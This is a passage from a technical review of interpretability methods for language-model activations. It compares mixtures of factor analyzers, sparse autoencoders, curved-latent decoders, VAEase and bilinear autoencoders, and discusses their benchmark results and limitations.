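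These numbers exaggerate the difference, because the two methods were tested differently. An SAE latent counted as interpretable if a language model judged that its published description fitted the token's context. The offset counted as interpretable if annotators saw a concept that was shared by the activation's neighbours in the region but weak or absent among the farthest points. Weighting by length also favours the mixture. A centre is an absolute position, so its length includes whatever all activations have in common. An SAE usually stores that common part in its offset c, which the score leaves out. A label such as "film genres" can also fit an activation while omitting most of what is in it.

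Shafran and colleagues compared the mixtures' reconstruction error, which measures what the decomposition omits, with that of SAEs that had 65,000 latents (Gemma) and 131,000 latents (Llama), using ten million activations from Wikipedia text.

| Mean squared error | SAE | Mixture, 1,000 regions | Mixture, 8,000 regions | Mixture, 32,000 regions | K-means, 32,000 centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
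| Gemma, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

Shafran and colleagues write that the SAEs reconstruct better in all settings, but their results show two exceptions. At layer 18 of Gemma the largest mixture does slightly better, and at layer 8 of Llama even K-means, which replaces an activation by its nearest centre, has less than a quarter of the SAE's error. The Llama result probably reflects a problem with how the SAE was run rather than a strength of the mixture. The largest mixture also stores 352,000 vectors, several times the number of decoder directions in the SAEs.

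In the K-means column, the error is 1.3 to 1.5 times the mixture's at every size, which suggests that ten local directions per region remove only about a quarter to a third of the error left by the centres. One would expect this if activations are sums of many features. Two activations in the "film genres" region share a topic but can differ in grammar, language, tone and much else, and ten directions don't cover all of these differences.

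### Locating a variable

Shafran and colleagues also ran the mixture on two tasks from MIB, a benchmark for methods of locating where a model stores a variable. The experimenter copies the part of the activation that supposedly contains the variable from one input into another and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. In RAVEL, the variables are a city's country, continent and language. For example, copying the country from Tokyo into Paris should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answers about the city's other attributes. In MCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the variable is the position of the correct option.

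Desiderata-based masking (DBM), a supervised procedure, picks the units that best match the variable for each of the mixture, the SAE and PCA. The DBM column in the table shows the same procedure applied to the activation's own coordinates. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is fully supervised because it learns a subspace for the variable directly.

| Accuracy (%) | PCA | SAE | Mixture | DBM | DAS |
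|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, MCQA | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
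| Llama, MCQA | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beats the SAE in every row and DBM in five of eight. These mixtures are smaller than those described above, with 25 to 250 regions. Shafran and colleagues trained them on the benchmark's own training examples and reported the best combination of size and rank. The SAEs were trained on general text, so some of the mixture's margin over them comes from training data that match the test.

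In an ablation on RAVEL in Gemma, using only the centres preserves the accuracy (86%, 64% and 59%). A single factor analyzer with no regions also matches the mixture on RAVEL, so the mixture's accuracy there does not depend on local geometry.

Using only the centres lowers the MCQA score in Gemma from 80% to 39%, and a single analyzer scores 35% in both models. Shafran and colleagues take this as support for local structure in more complex settings. But the single analyzer had only as many directions as one region. PCA, also a single global model, scored 77.9% and 74.3%, so the single analyzer's low score is more likely due to having too few directions. The mixture also scores below DBM on MCQA in both models. The benchmark is good evidence that a mixture can find useful subspaces, but weak evidence that dividing the space into regions is the reason.

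### Steering towards a centre or inside a region

A centre and a direction call for different edits. To steer towards region g, Shafran and colleagues move the activation part of the way to its centre:

x → (1 − α)x + αμ_g, with α between 0 and 1

To steer inside the region, they add an offset along its directions:

x → x + W_g v

where v gives the chosen step along each direction. The centre is a location, so moving towards it also removes a fraction α of whatever the activation contained before. The offset is a displacement and leaves the rest of the activation in place. In Llama's region for superheroes, moving to the centre promotes "Superman", "Batman" and "Gotham" together, while one of its directions promotes Superman and another the studio behind the films.

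On layer 18 of Gemma, adding multiples of the centre instead of moving towards it cut the mean steering score from 0.24 to 0.12, on a scale that goes up to 2. But for SAE latents, adding the direction scored slightly higher than moving towards it, at 0.195 against 0.177.

In the main steering test, the model continues the words "I think that" while the experimenters edit its activations. GPT-4o-mini scores each continuation from 0 to 2 for how well it matches the target concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the two. Shafran and colleagues tried 15 strengths for each of 250 randomly chosen centres or latents and kept the best.

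On Gemma, the mixture's median score is roughly twice the SAE's. On Llama, it is about a third higher, except at layer 8. In most settings, the mixture also beats difference-in-means, which steers along the difference between average activations with and without a concept. Two supervised methods beat both the mixture and the SAE: ReFT-r1, which learns a direction from labelled examples, and writing the concept into the prompt.

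The mixture leads because it matches the concept better. Its fluency in Gemma is lower than the SAE's (0.84 to 0.90 against 0.97 to 1.00), perhaps because the edit overwrites part of the context. Adding more regions did not consistently improve the results.

This test used only the centres, so it does not show that the local subspaces help. K-means centres, which the comparison leaves out, might steer about as well. The evidence for steering inside a region consists of lists of promoted tokens, which Shafran and colleagues present as qualitative because an individual direction depends on an arbitrary rotation.

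### A choice among regions is not a sum of features

Fel and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the mixture generates each activation from a single region, while superposition adds several features together. In block-sparsity terms, a mixture has exactly one active block per activation, plus a centre.

Suppose an activation is the sum of a point p on a weekday ring and a point q on a colour ring, both of length 1 and in orthogonal planes. A mixture has one region for each ring, both centred at the origin. The weekday region can reconstruct only p, and the colour region only q. They fit the activation equally well, so each has a responsibility of ½, and the reconstruction is ½p + ½q. The correct reconstruction is p + q, but the two weights can't both be 1, because responsibilities are the probabilities that each region produced the activation and must sum to 1.

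A small difference in length can also destroy the even split. If the colour point is 10% longer and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per coordinate, the odds in favour of the colour region are nearly 30,000 to 1, and the weekday disappears from the code. Averaging worked on the single circle because neighbouring regions gave two estimates of the same point, but here each region gives a different part of the activation.

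A mixture can represent the sum if it has a region for that combination with enough directions for both rings. But the number of combinations grows quickly. In the synthetic test on known manifolds, where each activation sums four features out of 128, there are about 10.7 million combinations, while a block dictionary needs 128 blocks.

The mixture's recovery R² on that test was about 0.38, lower than the SAE's and less than half that of the block-sparse featurizers. Fel and colleagues then kept the subspaces the mixture had learned but decoded them additively. For each activation, they picked the few subspaces that fit best and solved for their coordinates jointly by least squares, optionally with brief further training as a block-sparse model. This raised the recovery R² to about 0.88.

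The jump implies that the mixture's subspaces were much better than its way of combining them, although some of the gain could come from the further training. Fel and colleagues call the additive decoding a heuristic because it drops the assumption used to fit the mixture.

### How much the objection matters for language models

The synthetic features are equally strong and occur independently, which is close to the worst case for a mixture. Real activations may have one dominant property, such as the current token or topic, with weaker features around it. The mixture's nearly equal reconstruction error in layer 18 of Gemma is consistent with that. In such a layer, the choice of region would capture much of the activation, and leaving out the rest would lose less than 0.38 suggests.

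The benchmark results do not answer the objection, though. RAVEL, MCQA and the steering test each concern one variable or concept at a time, so a method that identifies only the dominant property of an activation could do well on all three. Someone who wants to know whether, for example, a model represents a sentence about film as both French and sarcastic needs the additive part. The mixture would have to capture both properties in the ten directions of its film region and learn them again in every other region where they occur, with nothing linking the copies.

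Mixtures can also have trouble with new combinations of features. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that when an activation falls outside the regions seen in training, the mixture assigns it to the nearest region, and the error can be high. A dictionary that sums features can represent an unfamiliar combination if it has learned each feature in it.

Fel and colleagues suggest a model in which several factor analyzers are active at once. It would give each explanation a probability, which block-sparse featurizers do not, and would let the analyzers' contributions add together. They leave building it to future work.

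## Latents that record a position on a curved surface

A dictionary can learn a ring directly. Each latent then has a presence value, a position and a curved map that turns the position into a point in activation space. A mixture of factor analyzers instead approximates the ring with flat pieces, and a block covers the whole plane the ring lies in.

### Presence, position and a learned map

Let s_g be the presence value of latent g, which is zero when its feature is absent and otherwise gives the feature's strength. Let u_g be its position, a list of one or a few numbers. The decoder is

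x̂ = c + Σ_g s_g γ_g(u_g)

where γ_g is a nonlinear function, for instance a small neural network, that training fits separately for each latent. The sparsity limit applies only to the presence values. The form follows the way Bhalla and colleagues define a manifold in activation space, with a smooth map that takes a few intrinsic coordinates into a small subspace.

If γ_g is linear, the latent is a block. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that a linear decoder's outputs always fill a flat subspace, while a nonlinear decoder's outputs can form a curved surface. A block that holds the weekday ring can therefore also decode points that aren't days, such as the ring's centre or the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday. A curved latent whose presence value is fixed at 1 can decode only points on the ring.

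### One angle, several harmonics

The simplest case is a plain circle, with an angle as the position:

γ(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ)

in two orthonormal directions. The code is one angle and one presence value. But these are just the polar coordinates of the plane, so when the strength can vary, the latent reaches exactly the same points as a block of size 2, with the same number of coordinates.

The curved latent gains something only when the ring has higher harmonics. With three harmonics of equal energy, the map is

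γ(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ)/√3

This curve spans six dimensions, like the three largest harmonics of the InceptionV1 curve block, but one angle is enough to locate a point on it. The counts below are for one latent and 768-dimensional activations.

| | Plain circle | Three harmonics |
|---|---|---|
| Active numbers, block | 2 | 6 |
| Active numbers, curved latent | 2 | 2 |
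| Decoder parameters, block | 1,536 | 4,608 |
| Decoder parameters, curved latent with fixed harmonics | 1,536 | 4,608 |
| Decoder parameters, curved latent with a learned map | 1,698 | 4,902 |

The learned map in the last row is a network with one hidden layer of 32 units that takes (cos θ, sin θ) to the coordinates in the subspace. The curved latent shortens the code but does not shrink the dictionary, because each harmonic still needs two directions.

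The curved latent also filters noise better than the block. If noise with variance σ² affects every coordinate, the block keeps the noise in all six dimensions, so its squared error is 6σ². Projecting to the nearest point on the curved latent's surface keeps only the noise along the surface's two dimensions, which reduces the error to about 2σ². Interference from other features would often act like such noise.

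Finding that nearest point is harder than encoding a block. An encoder could compute the angle from two linear readings of the first harmonic, but this ignores the other harmonics and, for small noise, gives an angle about 3.7 times less precise than a nearest-point search does. That search requires either an optimisation for each input or a nonlinear encoder trained to approximate the result.

The possible saving is also modest for many features. Fel and colleagues report that the concepts their blocks recover typically have two to four dimensions. Recording a position on a curve and a strength takes two numbers, so for these concepts it would save at most two numbers per active latent.

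### Coordinates, charts and closed curves

In a block with orthonormal directions, two valid choices of coordinates differ by a rotation or reflection. The coordinates of a curved latent are far less constrained. For any smooth function φ with a smooth inverse, the latent could record φ(u) instead of the position u, and its decoder could undo φ without changing any reconstruction.

For example, let φ(θ) = θ + ½ sin θ. Then φ changes 1.5 times as fast as θ near θ = 0 and half as fast near θ = π. Seven weekdays evenly spaced in θ would look crowded near φ = π, and a reader of these coordinates might conclude that the model represents those days as more similar.

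For a curve, measuring position as distance along it in activation space removes this freedom, except for the choice of starting point and direction. Bhalla and colleagues cite evidence that distances between representations reflect uncertainty about a concept's value, so these distances may be meaningful within the model. Surfaces are harder to handle. On a sphere, for example, no flat pair of coordinates preserves all distances, just as no flat map of the Earth does, so one has to compute distances through the decoder.

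Closed curves cause a separate problem, because a single coordinate that varies continuously around a circle must have the same value at some pair of opposite points. If f(θ) is the coordinate at angle θ, the difference f(θ) − f(θ + 180°) has the opposite sign half a turn later, so it is zero somewhere in between. The decoder gives the same output for both points, which are 2 apart on the unit circle, so its error on at least one of them is 1 or more. Always decoding to the centre gives an error of 1 everywhere, so its worst-case error is no larger.

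An encoder can avoid this problem if its output jumps, say from 1 back to 0 between December and January. But a neural network with ordinary activation functions is continuous, so it can only approximate the jump with a steep slope, and an input on that slope could decode as June.

There are several remedies:

- The designer can make the decoder periodic, so that 0 and 360° give the same point and the jump does no harm.
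- The encoder can output two numbers and rescale them to length 1, which uses one more number than the ring's intrinsic dimension.
- Two latents can cover overlapping arcs, which is a mild form of tiling.

The first two assume that the feature is a ring. A segment or a sphere needs a different arrangement, and in an unsupervised dictionary nobody knows beforehand which latent will represent which shape.

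### Confused codes and merged features

The presence value s should give strength and u should give position, but the reconstruction depends only on the product sγ(u). Multiplying s by any positive function h(u) and dividing γ(u) by h(u) leaves that product unchanged. Requiring every γ(u) to have length 1 removes this ambiguity. If the decoder can also take s as an input to the nonlinear map, the confusion can be worse, because s could then encode position. For example, s = 1 could mean Monday and s = 2 Tuesday.

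A flexible decoder can also merge unrelated features. If weekdays and colours never occur together, one latent could represent both, with a single coordinate that traces the weekday ring between 0 and 1 and a range of colours between 2 and 3. The latent's presence value would not distinguish them. Two unrelated features can also share a block, but each needs its own dimensions to keep their subspaces separate.

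With a powerful enough decoder, a variational autoencoder can reconstruct a finite training set perfectly using one coordinate, whatever the data's true structure, by fitting a curve that passes through every training activation. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* by Lu and colleagues cites a proof of this. A small number of coordinates is therefore evidence of a low-dimensional feature only if something limits the decoder or the reconstruction is also accurate on new data.

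A smooth curve may also reflect several features whose strengths vary together in the data. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues that one-dimensional features can produce curved structure in this way. Its examples are sets of latents from a 131,000-latent SAE for Gemini, whose activations form curved shapes for dates and colours. The latents came from exploratory inspection, so the examples show only that this can happen. A curved latent would fit such a shape as a single feature, even though several produced it. One could check for this by finding inputs on which the strengths vary independently and seeing whether activations leave the curve.

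### Coordinates that switch on for each input

Lu and colleagues come closest to a theory of coordinates with learned curved maps. They start from the variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder outputs a mean μ_j and a standard deviation σ_j for each latent j. The decoder receives a random sample z_j = μ_j + σ_j ε_j, where ε_j is standard normal noise. For activations with d numbers, training minimises the average of

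(d/2) ln(2πv) + ‖x − x̂‖²/2v + ½ Σ_j (μ_j² + σ_j² − ln σ_j² − 1)

where v is a noise variance that training learns too. The last sum is zero for any latent with μ_j = 0 and σ_j = 1, which is pure noise. A latent that carries a precise coordinate needs σ_j² to be about as small as v and costs about ½ ln(1/v), or 2.3 at v = 0.01 and 4.6 at v = 0.0001. The loss thus charges for each coordinate in use without a sparsity weight that somebody has to tune.

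But an ordinary VAE tends to use the same latents on every input. When a latent is noise on some inputs, the decoder has to ignore it there to avoid reconstruction error. A linear decoder can do so only by shrinking the latent's direction to zero, which makes the latent useless on all other inputs. Deeper decoders could in principle ignore different latents on different inputs, but Lu and colleagues argue that this takes so much capacity that overfitting becomes likely.

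Their model, VAEase, replaces z_j with (1 − σ_j)z_j before decoding. The decoder then receives almost exactly zero for noise-filled latents and almost unchanged values for precise ones. The factor 1 − σ_j acts as a presence value and z_j as a coordinate, but each coordinate has its own presence value, and the model does not link the coordinates of one manifold. Lu and colleagues warn against the simpler fix of giving the decoder σ_j as an extra input. The decoder could then ignore z_j and reconstruct the data from σ_j, which is the confusion of presence and position described above.

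The theorem assumes that the data lie on several manifolds, each a smoothly bent copy of a flat space of some dimension r, and that the model has at least as many latents as the sum of these dimensions. The encoder and decoder may be nonlinear, but their outputs can change only at a bounded rate. As v goes to zero, the best solutions reconstruct the data with an error that also goes to zero, and they use r latents on almost every point of an r-dimensional manifold. Using fewer latents would leave errors that are too large relative to v, and using more would add a penalty for the extra coordinates.

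Lu and colleagues prove the theorem by constructing a solution in which each manifold has its own coordinates and its own nonlinear map, and the decoder adds the maps' outputs. This is essentially the design in this section. However, the theorem guarantees only the number of active latents. Two short curves far apart could share one latent, each using a different part of the latent's range, and the number of active latents would be the same. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out merged features.

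The theorem doesn't cover rings, because a circle is not a bent copy of a line. It also covers unions of manifolds rather than sums, so applying it to sums of four features out of 128 would mean treating each of the 10.7 million combinations as a separate manifold. The width condition would then require more than 40 million latents. An additive decoder might need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

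In the first synthetic test, 500,000 points lie on three flat four-dimensional subspaces of a 40-dimensional space. For the second, Lu and colleagues generated four manifolds in a 100-dimensional space by passing random noise through small networks. They averaged each latent's activity over a manifold and counted the latents whose average was above a threshold.

| Active latents on | True dimensions | SAE, L1 penalty | SAE, logarithmic penalty | SAE, TopK | VAE | VAEase |
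|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subspace 1 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Flat subspace 2 | 4 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| Flat subspace 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 13 | 4 |
| Generated manifold 1 | 5 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 17 | 5 |
| Generated manifold 2 | 5 | 26 | 28 | 12 | 21 | 5 |
| Generated manifold 3 | 10 | 39 | 39 | 18 | 20 | 11 |
| Generated manifold 4 | 10 | 29 | 31 | 19 | 19 | 11 |

All the models reconstruct the data almost perfectly, so the counts are comparable. TopK was limited to four latents per point in the first test, but it used different ones for different points of the same subspace. The VAE's count of 13 is close to 12, the sum of the three dimensions, as expected from a model that keeps the same latents active for every point.

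The second test may involve no curvature, though. The generating networks have two linear layers, a leaky ReLU, and a hidden layer whose width r equals the manifold's dimension. If the leaky ReLU comes only between the layers, as is usual, each output is a linear function of the r hidden values, and the "nonlinear" manifolds are flat subspaces with unevenly spread points. Both tests also have fewer true dimensions than the space has, so neither involves superposition.

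**Images and language-model activations.** With deep convolutional decoders, VAEase used 16.2 latents per image on handwritten digits and 12.4 on pictures of clothing, while the VAE used 18.0 and 18.1 and had slightly higher error. The set of active latents hardly varied across the digit images, differing on average by 0.49 latents between images of different digits and 0.31 between images of the same digit. It varied more across the clothing images, by 2.11 latents between classes and 0.68 within them.

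Lu and colleagues also trained VAEase and a TopK SAE on about 2.1 million 512-dimensional activations from a Pythia language model. VAEase had a reconstruction error of 39.5 with 22.5 active latents, while the SAE had 45.1 with 30. But both models had a linear decoder here, so the result supports VAEase as a way to get sparse codes but doesn't test curved latents on language models. Both also had only 300 latents, fewer than the activations have dimensions, whereas SAEs for interpretability usually have many times more latents than dimensions. Lu and colleagues did not examine what the latents mean.

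### Nonlinear decoders for language models

It is hard to find a published dictionary, trained on a network's activations, that gives each latent a presence value and curved coordinates. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* describes a search for manifolds among the latents of an existing SAE and mentions that architectures built for the purpose were still in development. Block-sparse featurizers have appeared since Bhalla and colleagues called for new designs, but their decoders are linear. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) approaches the same problem differently, using quadratic latents.

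The closest large-scale experiments keep one number per latent and make the decoder nonlinear. In *Deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too*, Armaan Abraham trained SAEs with 24,576 latents, 128 of them active, on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with one or two ordinary ReLU layers on each side of the sparse layer. In a smaller comparison with 12,288 latents, the deeper SAE reconstructed better at the same sparsity, as expected from a more flexible model. Automatic explanations of its latents were at least as accurate as those for a standard SAE.

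That result is weaker than it looks. The deeper SAEs had more dead latents, which almost never fire, and Abraham thinks this almost certainly affects the scores. He also did not match the SAEs' parameter counts. He suggests two possible reasons why depth doesn't scramble the latents. Superposition may not fully explain why SAEs work, or the extra layers may just group linear features that occur together and then separate them again.

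Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, add squares, cubes and products of latents to the decoder while keeping the encoder linear:

x̂ = c + Az + λ₂B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z)

Here z ⊗ z lists all products of two latents, z ⊗ z ⊗ z lists all products of three, and A, B and Γ hold a direction for each latent, each pair and each triple, respectively. A full B would be very large, so the model builds B and Γ from a small shared subspace, which adds about 3% to the parameters on GPT-2 Small. When only one latent is active, its output traces a cubic curve as its value grows, so that value sets both the strength and the position on the curve.

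Across four language models, the largest of them Gemma 2 2B, PolySAE raised the average F1 of probes on its latents by about 8% at similar reconstruction error. Koromilas and colleagues intend the products to represent composition rather than geometry. For example, when "star" and "coffee" are both active, their product can add a direction for the brand Starbucks. The learned weights barely correlate with how often latents occur together (0.06), which suggests that the products capture more than co-occurrence.

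### What the interpreter loses

In a standard SAE, a latent always pushes the activation in the same direction, so one can compute a fixed connection strength from the weights alone by comparing that direction with the directions a later layer reads. For a latent that records a position on a ring, the connection strength depends on the position. If a later neuron reads the horizontal axis of the ring's plane, a small increase in the angle has no effect at 0°, lowers the neuron's input at 90° and raises it at 270°. A person can plot this effect over the whole ring because the ring has only one coordinate, but this becomes much harder with three or four coordinates.

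In a decoder with shared nonlinear layers, a latent's effect also depends on which other latents are active. Koromilas and colleagues describe this for PolySAE, where the contribution of "star" changes when "coffee" is present. Abraham acknowledges that the extra layers in his SAEs make it harder to see how latents relate to the model's mechanisms, and he notes in a comment that a linear output would be easier to use in other analyses. Adding the outputs of separate maps γ_g avoids the dependence on latents in other groups.

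Steering changes in a similar way. Suppose seven weekdays sit evenly on a unit circle, and someone computes the vector that moves Monday to Tuesday. Adding the same vector to Friday gives a point 1.32 from the centre whose nearest day is Thursday. A curved latent replaces the vector with a change of position, from u to u′, and the edit is

x → x + s(γ(u′) − γ(u))

This edit keeps the feature on its curve, whereas Bhalla and colleagues argue that changing a single SAE latent pushes the activation off the curve. But the edit depends on the current position, so an encoder error puts the result in the wrong place. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) describes the same dependence in a model of molecules, where a nonlinear predictor of a chemical property replaces a linear one. The steering direction is the predictor's gradient at the current molecule, so it has to be recomputed after every step.

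The decoder may also perform computation that the network does not perform at that point, or hide computation that the network has already done. Consider an activation that contains November, the number four and the answer "March" to a question about four months after November. A linear decoder needs a separate latent or block to represent March. A deep decoder could take November and four and add them itself, using one fewer latent, and a person reading the latents might conclude that the model had not yet computed the answer.

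A sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, since it applies only to the code, not to what the decoder does with it. Lu and colleagues similarly note that adding an attention layer to a VAE's decoder could turn a sparse code into a dense combination of dictionary directions. Limiting each latent to its own small map helps, because a map that receives only the November latent's coordinate cannot add four to it.

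One can also train blocks first and then fit a curve inside each block, much as Fel and colleagues fitted flexible grids to blocks from SDXL. This keeps the decoder linear and provides positions for steering. However, it does not shorten the code during training, and any features mixed within a block stay mixed.

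## Quadratic latents and nonlinear encoders

A curved decoder changes how a latent contributes to the reconstruction, but a standard SAE encoder still determines whether the latent fires from a single linear projection of the activation. No single projection can pick out a whole ring. If the weekday ring is centred on the origin, a direction that gives a high value for one day gives a low value on the opposite side. One remedy is a latent that computes a quadratic function of the activation.

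### Multiplying two readings

A bilinear autoencoder, which Thomas Dooms and Ward Gauderis develop in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, gives latent j two directions, l_j and r_j, and multiplies the two readings:

f_j(x) = (l_j · x)(r_j · x)

In the plane, a latent with l = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1) has the value x₁x₂. Its level sets, the curves where the value is constant, are hyperbolas. A latent with l = r = (1, 0) has the value x₁², and its level sets are pairs of parallel lines. Neither encloses a region, but x₁² + x₂², the sum of two such latents, has circles as level sets, and x₁² + 4x₂² has ellipses. Any weighted sum of latents is a quadratic form xᵀQx with Q symmetric. The sum x₁² + x₂² has the same value at every point of a weekday ring and is zero at the ring's centre. It is also the squared length by which a block-sparse featurizer ranks its blocks.

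The formula has no offset, so f(−x) = f(x), and no combination of latents can distinguish a day from its opposite on a ring centred at the origin. The latents can distinguish them if the ring's centre is away from the origin, with points at (cos θ, sin θ, h). Then x₁x₃ = h cos θ and x₂x₃ = h sin θ, which together give the position.

### Training on products

The autoencoder reconstructs X, the table of all products of two coordinates of x. Each latent is a linear reading of this table, and the decoder reuses the encoder's weights:

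X̂ = BᵀBX

Row j of B lists the products of the entries of l_j and r_j. For an activation of 1,024 numbers, X has about a million entries. Dooms and Gauderis avoid writing it out by expanding the squared error:

‖X̂ − X‖² = fᵀKf − 2‖f‖² + ‖X‖², with K_ij = (l_i · l_j)(r_i · r_j)

This needs only the latents, the activation's length and the inner products between directions.

Working with products has two drawbacks. If an activation is the sum of four features, its product table contains four squares and six cross terms, so a sum of four terms becomes a sum of ten. Also, X̂ is generally not the product table of any vector, so it does not directly give the reconstructed activation that must be put back into the network to compute the CE score.

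The encoder has no ReLU, so latents are rarely exactly zero. Dooms and Gauderis instead penalise each latent's Hoyer density over the n tokens in a batch:

(‖f‖₁/‖f‖₂ − 1)/(√n − 1)

The penalty is 0 for a latent that responds to a single token and 1 for one that responds equally to all. Multiplying every value by a constant leaves the penalty unchanged, so it does not cause shrinkage. An "ordered" variant nests the latents like a Matryoshka SAE, but at every possible width, which pushes the important latents to the front. A "mixed" variant passes the latents through a narrow linear layer, whose units are sums of latents and can therefore have closed level sets. A "combined" variant does both.

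Dooms and Gauderis trained these on layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with 16,384 latents. Density could fall from 0.6 to 0.2 without increasing reconstruction error. Mixing improved the trade-off between density and error, while ordering made it worse.

Dooms and Gauderis also compared the bilinear autoencoder's reconstruction with that of a TopK SAE with 50 active latents, though they call the comparison unfair because the SAE reconstructs x and not X. For activations of length 1, an error of s on x corresponds to about 2s − s²/2 on X. After this correction, the bilinear autoencoder reconstructs better in most layers, but it is allowed to use all of its latents on every token. When they kept only the k largest latents, they needed k above 500 for a competitive reconstruction, so the advantage depends on a much less sparse code.

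### Picked and unpicked shapes

Dooms and Gauderis look for manifolds by using the mixed variant's narrow layer to find latents that interact strongly, then combining ten of them into one quadratic form. The main eigenvectors of the form's matrix give a three-dimensional subspace. They plot the quarter of 256,000 activations with the strongest response.

Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 candidates and published the four most interesting. In one, senses of "new" form a triangle, and in another, the first digits of a year form a circle, both off-centre. The other two, for subordinating conjunctions and negated verbs, look linear. Dooms and Gauderis report that most concepts seemed linear, although about half of the candidates showed some additional nonlinear structure.

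The first four latents, which were not hand-picked, are less striking. The first has words such as "global" on one side and words such as "believe" on the other. These two groups probably share a subspace without being related. The second latent responds to a comma followed by "and", the third to "if" clauses along a single direction, and the fourth to "at the".

Plotting only strong responses can create a shape. If the form is x₁² + x₂² and the activations are a featureless round cloud, keeping the strongest quarter leaves a ring with an empty middle. Dooms and Gauderis warn of such illusory gaps. Keeping only strong responses would not sort the points by digit, though, so the order of the points around the circle of years is better evidence than the circle's outline.

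The follow-up *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins et al., 2026) reports that multi-dimensional shapes are very common and that composite latents systematically improve reconstruction in language models.

### What the weights reveal without inputs

A ReLU latent's weights give its direction and threshold, but how often it overlaps with another latent depends on the data. A quadratic latent has no threshold, so its matrix describes its response to every possible activation. The similarity of two quadratic latents is (l_i · l_j)(r_i · r_j). A sum of latents also has a matrix, so it can be analysed the same way.

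This also allows exact comparisons between whole autoencoders. Dooms and Gauderis compare the matrices BᵀB and find over 99% similarity between training runs with different random seeds. Much of this similarity may come from the method, because without the density penalty the model is a linear autoencoder on X, and the best linear autoencoder is PCA, which normally has one solution. The requirement that each latent be a product of two readings complicates this a little. Individual latents are less similar, scoring 0.5 to 0.6 across autoencoders with different penalties, while an autoencoder compared with itself scores 0.65 to 0.8.

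The weights also cannot show which shape the activations form. The quadratic form x₁² + x₂² fits a ring as well as it fits two unrelated features on perpendicular axes. Dooms and Gauderis find the subspace from the weights alone, but they need activations to see that it contains a circle and tokens to learn that it relates to years.

### The amortisation gap

An encoder also has to work out which latents are present when their directions overlap. For a given dictionary, the best sparse code solves an optimisation problem, and the amortisation gap is how far the encoder's one-pass code falls short of that solution. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that a linear encoder followed by a ReLU must have such a gap if there are more features than dimensions and any two features can occur together.

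For example, suppose three directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ lie in a plane at 120° to each other, and the encoder reads along the directions themselves. For the activation d₁, the readings are 1, −½ and −½, and the ReLU returns the correct code (1, 0, 0). For d₁ + d₂, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the code is (½, ½, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). Doubling the encoder's weights corrects the second code but makes the first one wrong. No other weights work either. Since d₂ or d₃ may accompany d₁ in any amount, the first latent's encoder weights must be orthogonal to both, and the only such vector in the plane is zero.

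The theorem is a worst-case result because it requires the exact code for every allowed combination of features. O'Neill and colleagues consider it consistent with earlier proofs that a one-pass encoder recovers most randomly drawn codes. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much the gap matters in practice.

They first tested it on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three features active at a time, and scored each method by how well its codes correlate with the true ones. Given the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than a linear one, and optimising the code for each input scored highest. When the dictionary also had to be learned, sparse coding, which optimises each code throughout training, scored over 10% higher than the rest. Optimising the codes only after training an SAE gave little benefit.

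*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports the same pattern. Replacing an SAE's encoder with a per-input solver while keeping the SAE's dictionary works less well than learning a dictionary with that solver. A weak encoder seems to make training find a worse dictionary, so a better encoder added later cannot fully fix the problem.

O'Neill and colleagues then trained three methods on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, with 16,896 latents each and 406 million tokens. One was the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), a form of sparse coding, which they ran with 100 optimisation steps per batch. They scored 500 random latents from each method with automatic explanations.

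| | Linear encoder | One hidden layer | LCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised squared error | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.070 |
| Average active latents | 35.7 | 31.1 | 18.6 |
| Dead latents | 11% | 22% | 0% |
| Median F1 of explanations | about 0.6 | 0.83 | about 0.6 |

The hidden layer gives lower error with fewer active latents, and its latents are easier to explain. The low LCA score is less informative because O'Neill and colleagues say they did not optimise that method for the experiment's scale. They used only an L1-trained SAE as the baseline and left newer SAEs such as TopK to future work.

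### Subtracting one direction at a time

Matching pursuit, the signal-processing method behind the block version described earlier, is another way to close the gap. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, build an SAE whose encoder has no separate weight matrix. The encoder applies the same greedy selection to single decoder directions. After each pick, it sets the latent's value to D_jᵀr, where r is the current residual, and subtracts that latent's contribution from r, but it does not refit the earlier values.

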